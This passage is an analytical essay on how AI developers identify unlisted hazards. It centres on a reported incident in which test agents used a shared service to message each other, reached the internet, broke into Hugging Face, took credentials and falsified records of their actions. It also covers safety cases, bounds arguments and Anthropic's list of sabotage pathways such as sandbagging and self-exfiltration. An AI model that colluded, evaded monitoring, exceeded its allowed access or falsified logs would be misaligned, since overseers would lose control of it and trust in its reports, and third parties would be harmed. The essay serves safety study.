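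Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The agents rarely gave up. Some used the software service to leave messages for each other, and some reached the internet through it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on its servers, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

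Nobody had stopped the agents' search after their earlier attempts. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message on May 12, during training, and an internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access later that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the software service. Staff then blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages.

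Testing resumed on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages through the same service. This resembles Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy, although the people leading the response had not yet understood the message board's importance and so were not specifically trying to close it. The service also shows the weakness of approving tools in advance, since OpenAI had provided it partly so that agents would not need direct internet access.

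OpenAI and METR emphasise different motives for the attack. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to find solutions online. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct code for any task, but after reading the published paper on the test, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code.

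METR's explanation is more convincing for the attack itself, because the agents had little reason to steal codes they could already produce. OpenAI's account also describes agents that carried on, for the reason METR gives, days after finding the correct code. But METR mainly studied the week of the attack, and it had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the analysis. METR found errors in that analysis and could not rule out deliberate deception.

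The agents attacked another company to learn about a rule that did not apply to them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the code. To predict the attack, an analyst would have had to guess both the agents' goal and their false belief that the rule applied.

### What earlier lists had named

OpenAI's hazard list already included the general category, so the gap was in the threat models. The company tracked cybersecurity and was studying long-range autonomy, and researchers had known about reward hacking for years.

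In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes how wrong her initial picture of the attack was. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers, and that they wanted to steal the answers. Investigators instead found a large group whose members sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Agents were also developing ways to falsify records of their own actions. Cotra already knew an attack had taken place, so working out what had happened was easier than forecasting it. This is only one expert's experience, but it suggests that even a specialist who had listed "AI agents break into another company" as a hazard could have planned for a very different event.

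Coordination was a conceivable hazard. A few of the documents in the AI Risk Repository mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messages grew out of that training. Nobody seems to have listed the combination of impossible tasks, persistent agents and a service through which separate test runs could communicate. In its technical report, OpenAI warns that agents can build attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

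An analyst using STPA might have identified the shared service as a possible channel between agents, if the diagram included it, but would have been much less likely to identify the motive. A developer could still have closed the channel without knowing the motive.

### How ability and inclination limit the search

A system cannot use a path beyond its abilities, and it may decline to use one it finds. Some of OpenAI's agents saw the message board and refused to take part because they considered the activity unethical. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models would compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

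That is a large improvement, but the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and it took only one to start the main message board. Agents also influenced each other, so their decisions were not independent. METR found that of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

Models can also gain abilities quickly, as OpenAI found when Astra reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A developer that relies on a model being unable to find a path has to check again with each new model.

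### Protecting what almost every plan needs

Even if nobody can predict an AI system's methods, some of its *instrumental goals* are predictable. These are goals that serve many different aims, such as getting information, computing power and access to other systems. OpenAI observed agents collecting information, credentials and access for the group, even when these did not help with the agents' own tasks.

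Defenders can therefore protect credentials and network connections without knowing an agent's goal, much as reactor operators can restore cooling without knowing what interrupted it. This answers the chess argument well because defenders do not have to predict each move if they can deny the system something nearly every plan requires.

A list of instrumental goals is not a complete answer, because what an agent finds useful depends partly on what it believes. OpenAI's agents became interested in falsifying their records because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found falsified records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, although all the falsifications seemed to be small trials. Logs therefore need protection too, particularly if people plan to use them to find out what went wrong. Hugging Face also could not have learned from such a list that it was about to become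 a target.

Developers can also act on failed attempts. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had covered these tests, the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this could stop a search after a failed attempt, so the assumption that searches continue after failure may not hold.

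### Letting defenders search first

Defenders can use AI to look for open paths before an attacker or a misbehaving agent finds them. OpenAI is developing automated tests in which its own models repeatedly attack its defences, and it expects models to do most security work soon. A copy of the model that runs a misbehaving agent should find many of the same paths. The defender can also give the copy source code and extra time, then close each path it finds.

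The defender's search has to be very thorough, though. Suppose 10 of 100 paths are open. A system that can try 50 paths has more than a 99.9% chance of finding at least one open path. If the defender finds and closes nine of them first, the chance is still 50%. If staff also notice one failed attempt in ten and stop the system when they do, the chance falls to about 10%, so searching first works much better with monitoring.

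An AI search can serve as a risk identification procedure because it can find paths that no person has suggested, but it still needs a target. OpenAI recommends using AI agents to test whether they can break a system's *security invariants*, which are rules that should always hold, such as a rule that a test run must never reach the internet. This kind of search can find an unlisted path to a breach that somebody has already defined, but it would not find a harm that breaks none of the rules, such as users becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

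The search can also be dangerous. ExploitGym was meant to find out what models could do so that OpenAI could choose suitable safeguards, but the agents caused real damage during the test. A developer that asks capable agents to look for unknown weaknesses needs containment that does not depend on knowing them in advance.

People also have to recognise what the search has found. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing credits. They say they could not feasibly have examined so much material in that time without AI. However, their AI reviewers often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A developer relying on such a reviewer could miss a new hazard even with evidence of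 it in its records.

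## Requiring proof of safety instead of a list of dangers

When people search for hazards, with guide words or AI agents, they usually treat a system as safe until somebody finds a problem. A regulator could reverse that presumption with a rule of *affirmative safety*, which requires a developer to show that risk is acceptably low before it proceeds. This seems to avoid the problem of unlisted hazards, because a regulator who doubts that a system is safe doesn't have to say what is wrong with it.

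Wasil and colleagues proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to show that their risks stay below set limits. Regulators would choose the categories of risk and the highest acceptable probability for each. As an illustration, they set the limit at 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They don't specify whether these limits apply to each model, each year or the whole industry, and a regulator would have to decide that first.

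The regulator therefore still starts with a list. One of the eight example categories is serious threats to national security that the others do not adequately cover, again with a probability limit of 1 in 100,000. This makes the developer responsible for some unlisted hazards, but nobody has a method precise enough to show that the combined probability of these hazards is below the limit.

The evidence depends less on a list of dangers than the thresholds do. Wasil and colleagues suggest that developers could train two models to behave identically on a set of inputs, even though one model follows instructions only when it infers that it is being watched. The developers would then have to tell the models apart by examining their internal activity. Another test is whether developers can predict what a model will do in a new situation. Regulators could also ask for evidence about the training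 process, protection against theft, emergency plans and safety culture. Independent assessors could judge safety culture from interviews and past decisions, as they do at nuclear plants. A developer that does not understand its model could fail these tests even if nobody had named a harm that might result.

### From a top claim to evidence

A developer would normally present its evidence as a *safety case*, a type of structured argument that Britain's nuclear industry has used since 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe". The developer divides this claim into narrower ones until it has evidence to support each one.

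Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose six steps for AI. A company that wanted to use a research agent internally might apply them as follows:

| Step | Example | What somebody has to list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the system and the decision | Run 1,000 copies of the agent, with monitoring, for six months | Everything connected to the agent |
| 2. Specify unacceptable outcomes | The agent's weights leave the company's servers | The ways a catastrophe could come about |
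| 3. Justify assumptions about its use | Monitoring is always on, and outsiders cannot reach the agent | The conditions that the argument depends on |
| 4. Divide the system into parts | One agent with its monitor | Nothing new |
| 5. Assess each part alone | One agent copies the weights to an outside server | The ways one part could cause each outcome |
| 6. Assess the parts together | Several agents each send out a fragment too small to raise an alarm | The ways the parts could interact |

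The second step matters most for unlisted hazards. The claim that a system will not cause a catastrophe covers every hazard, but nobody can test it directly, so the developer replaces it with narrower claims. The original claim follows only if the narrower ones cover every way a catastrophe could happen. In one example, Feakins and colleagues support the claim that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact by examining two hazards, a model that hides its real aims and a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction. They chose these two as illustrations, but even perfect evidence about both would not rule out a catastrophic cyberattack.

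Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument a developer could use in the later steps:

- **Inability:** The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** It could not cause one given the measures that restrict it.
- **Trustworthiness:** It could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- **Deference:** AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it to be safe.

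To argue that a model is unable to cause a harm, a red team lists strategies that a user or the model could use to cause it. The team then designs simpler tasks that the model must be able to do to carry out those strategies. If the model fails these tasks even after training on them, it probably cannot carry out the strategies. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, and ask only that it be about as good at finding them as the users and AI systems are. That may be a fair standard against ordinary criminals, but people will struggle to meet it against a system that searches better than they do. Control arguments have the same weakness, because they rely on a red team to look for ways around the restrictions on the model.

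A trustworthiness argument needs no list of pathways to harm, because if a model always follows its developer's rules, nobody has to work out what would happen if it broke them. But the developer needs to test a representative set of situations, and Clymer and colleagues warn that some inputs may be too rare to appear in testing yet common enough to occur in use. The repaired GPT-4o model that still misbehaved in what looked like coding sessions is an example. A deference argument leaves the search for missing hazards to AI advisers, which may miss them too.

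### Limiting what a system can affect

A developer does not need a list of harmful strategies if it limits what a system can affect, whatever the system tries to do. This is a *bounds argument*. For example, if an agent can pay only with a prepaid card holding $500, the developer knows it cannot spend more than $500 without having to imagine everything it might buy.

A stricter bound might apply to a model that helps chemists choose which drug to test next. Suppose it can output only a number from 1 to 1,024, each standing for a molecule the chemists have already examined. The worst it can do with one answer is choose the most harmful of those molecules. The chemists may have overlooked a danger in that molecule, as Grünenthal did with thalidomide, but they could have made the same mistake without the model.

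The cost is that the model cannot propose a new molecule, explain its choice or warn that all 1,024 are poor. If the company lets it write 1,000 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, the number of possible answers rises from 1,024 to:

27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹

Nobody can examine that many answers in advance. The bound also weakens with repeated use. Each choice among 1,024 options carries 10 bits of information, so 800 choices carry 8,000 bits, enough to send about 1,000 characters of ordinary computer text to anyone who knew the code.

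Bounds arguments still require a list of the channels through which a system can act. One overlooked channel can defeat the bound, as when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for installing software. A list of channels is still an improvement on a list of harms, because it is usually much shorter and engineers can check it by inspecting the system. However, a bound limits only one kind of effect. The agent with $500 cannot bankrupt its owner by overspending, but it could buy a web address that resembles a bank's and use it for fraud.

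This approach suits narrow systems best. People pay for general-purpose agents largely because the agents can write freely, use tools and reach the internet, and a tight bound would take away much of that ability.

### What a mathematical guarantee leaves out

Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe an approach with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

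The specification for a warehouse robot might require that the robot never hit a person at more than walking pace. A proof would cover every sequence of movements the robot could make, including those no tester would have tried. But the robot could still park in front of a fire exit, and the proof would remain correct because nobody had put fire exits in the specification.

Someone proving that a system is safe does not have to list the ways it could cause a harm, but still has to say what counts as harm. A 1930 specification for a safe refrigerant would probably have required a chemical that was not poisonous, did not burn and rarely reacted with anything. CFCs would have met it. To rule them out, the specification would have had to mention the ozone layer, and the world model would have had to include the stratosphere.

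A broader specification could require a system to leave much of the world as it would otherwise have been, which might catch some harms nobody had named. It would also forbid many useful actions, and somebody would still have to choose which features of the world to measure.

The proofs are also hard to produce. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees of safety properties for frontier AI systems. Feakins and colleagues doubt that such methods can work for large, general-purpose neural networks, since engineers have long questioned whether they are practical for much simpler software. AI systems could help write the proofs, and a computer can check a proof too complicated for people to follow, but people would still have to decide what the specification should forbid.

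### Anthropic's changing claim about coverage

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no omitted threat model posed a substantial risk, a promise that Collman and colleagues criticised. Anthropic needed this case to show that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it could not show this, it would treat the model as having passed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards.

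Anthropic applied this principle that month to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out, so it released the model with stronger protections. Doubt counted against the developer, as affirmative safety requires, but the doubt concerned a hazard already on the list. To prove that every omitted threat model is minor, a company would have to know something about threat models it had not thought of, and the policy did not explain how it could.

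The 2025 policy also promised an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would have had to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company dropped this promise when it replaced the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now recommends that every developer provide a "strong argument" at certain thresholds, but does not commit to providing one itself if competitors do not. It says a company that met such standards alone would fall behind less careful rivals.

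Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report made a more modest claim about coverage. To assess the risk of sabotage by the company's models, it described eight pathways. A model could do safety research badly on purpose, tamper with particular experiments, hide weaknesses in code, or poison the training data of later models. It could copy itself to an outside server or run unmonitored inside the company. It could also sabotage research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

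The eight pathways are intermediate events that Anthropic expects nearly all catastrophic sabotage to pass through, much as nearly every severe reactor accident passes through core damage. The approach is sensible, but the nuclear version has a physical basis that Anthropic's lacks. Anthropic acknowledges this, writing that it does not believe "the space of such risks is deeply understood". It claims only that these pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover the "vast majority" of the relevant risk.

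This is more honest than the 2025 promise, and the reference to similar safeguards is useful because one safeguard can stop many pathways. But that reference also makes the claim hard to test. If someone proposes a ninth pathway that existing safeguards would stop, Anthropic can count it as covered. Only a pathway that gets past the safeguards would count against the claim, and people might not discover one until it had caused harm.

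"Vast majority" also leaves room for a large share of the remaining risk. Let *s* be the share of the original risk that the pathways cover, and *f* the fraction of that covered risk that remains after safeguards. If the safeguards do nothing about the rest, the fraction of the original risk that remains is:

*s* × *f* + (1 − *s*)

If the analysed pathways cover 95% of the risk and safeguards remove 99% of that part, about 6% of the original risk remains, and more than four-fifths of it comes from pathways nobody analysed. As a developer gets better at dealing with the hazards on its list, unlisted hazards make up more of the remaining risk, though broad safeguards would reduce their share.

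### The August report and outside reviewers

Anthropic kept the same eight pathways in its next Risk Report, published in August 2026. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is less confident than before in an assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in ability.

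The contractor chats show how a safety case can fail even for a listed hazard. Anthropic had described filters that block help with biological weapons as one of its main protections, but they did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, a period that includes the February assessment. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this was an error in the third step, where the developer justifies its assumptions about how people will use the system.

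The August report explicitly claims that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects this claim in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He calls the eight pathways a plausible list, but argues that a developer's success against eight dangers it designed safeguards for is weak evidence about a ninth. The list would be better evidence if it resembled a "held out test set", meaning problems kept back during a system's development.

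This criticism is convincing, and a developer could act on it by asking outsiders to write 20 sabotage pathways, keeping them from the people who design the safeguards, and testing how many the safeguards stop. The claim to cover the vast majority of the risk would look weak if the safeguards stopped only 12 and much stronger if they stopped all 20, although the outsiders might have missed the same possibilities as the developer.

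Outside reviewers have already found gaps in companies' risk reports. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It pointed out that AI could add to the danger by speeding up research before it could fully automate it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* criticised several companies for omitting the possibility that bad behaviour could spread between copies of a model while people are using it. Anthropic did discuss this for its Mythos model, but Redwood thought the company's overall assessment did not adequately reflect that discussion. OpenAI's agents spread unauthorised behaviour in a similar way when they recruited one another through a message board.

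Reviewers can also persuade a developer to revise its case. METR examined an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and received a revised version before it finished. But such reviews are mostly optional. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

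### Arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, objected to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. The objection is especially serious for unlisted hazards, because someone who wants to finish a safety case has little reason to look for another claim to prove.

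The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel had reached a very hot pipe. All 14 people aboard died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's recent safety case. He found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They had listed a fire hazard in the part of the aircraft where the fire began but badly underrated it. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the design flaws and prevented the accident.

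Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to discourage this attitude. Clymer and colleagues want evaluators to review a separate risk case alongside the safety case, effectively putting the AI system on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases. The historical correction is fair, but it is not a strong reason against having someone argue against the safety case.

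Another response is *eliminative argumentation*, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Analysts list reasons to doubt each claim. The claim might be false, the evidence might be unreliable, or the conclusion might not follow from the evidence. They become more confident as they eliminate these doubts. If they have raised 12 and eliminated nine, they report nine out of 12. The method gives them a reason to search for objections, but they can count only the doubts somebody has raised, so they could reach 12 out of 12 without having considered a hazard that later causes an accident.

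### Failures too rare to observe

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini raised a different problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They concluded that testing could not establish the very low failure rates required of some critical software, and that other available evidence could not fill the gap. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of failure-free testing to support that figure from tests alone. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the testing would take about 340 years.

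Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of catastrophe, which raises the same problem. If the limit applied to each year of operation, the developer would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe, under unchanging conditions, to show that the system met it.

When aviation regulators approve aircraft software, they rely heavily on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. Feakins and colleagues similarly criticise AI safety cases because they often begin only after the developer has finished the model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout the design, not just because it did not crash in tests. AI developers could record their decisions in the same way. But nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line, so evidence about its development will reveal less than it does for conventional software.

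### When nobody can meet the burden

If no developer can prove that its system is safe, a regulator who enforces the rule strictly must stop all development. A regulator who wants to avoid this will be tempted to accept weak arguments. An impossible standard can also encourage developers to hide problems. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic explained that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

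These are good objections to demanding certainty, but a regulator can set a lower standard. British safety law often requires companies to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means they can stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A regulator could also demand stronger proof for systems that could do more harm, and withdraw approval when new evidence undermines a safety case.

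The thalidomide case shows why the burden of proof can matter even when nobody can name the hazard. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug in the United States, where the law required applicants to show that new drugs were safe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. She later asked about reports of nerve damage and then about the drug's safety in pregnancy, but she did not have to prove that it caused birth defects. When that danger became known in November 1961, the drug was still not on general sale there. Trial supplies harmed some American babies, but the delay protected many others.

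The delay did patients little harm, because they could take other sedatives. If a drug is the only treatment for a fatal disease, the same caution can kill people. Regulators therefore have to consider what people lose by waiting when they decide how much proof to require, and AI regulators would have to do the same.

California legislators considered a version of this rule for AI in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Clymer and colleagues cite. The original bill would have exempted developers from many of its other requirements if they could make a "positive safety determination" ruling out hazardous capabilities. It listed a few such capabilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction and very damaging cyberattacks, and then added other threats of comparable severity. Legislators later replaced this approach with a duty to take reasonable care, and the governor vetoed the bill. SB 53,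 which California adopted in 2025, does not require developers to prove that their models are safe.

The EU's code of practice comes closer to affirmative safety. Developers who sign it agree to proceed only if they judge a model's systemic risks acceptable, and they must explain that judgement to the AI Office. Developers still make the initial decision and identify most of the risks. Officials can ask about a hazard a developer has left out, but only if they think of it themselves or hear about it from someone else.
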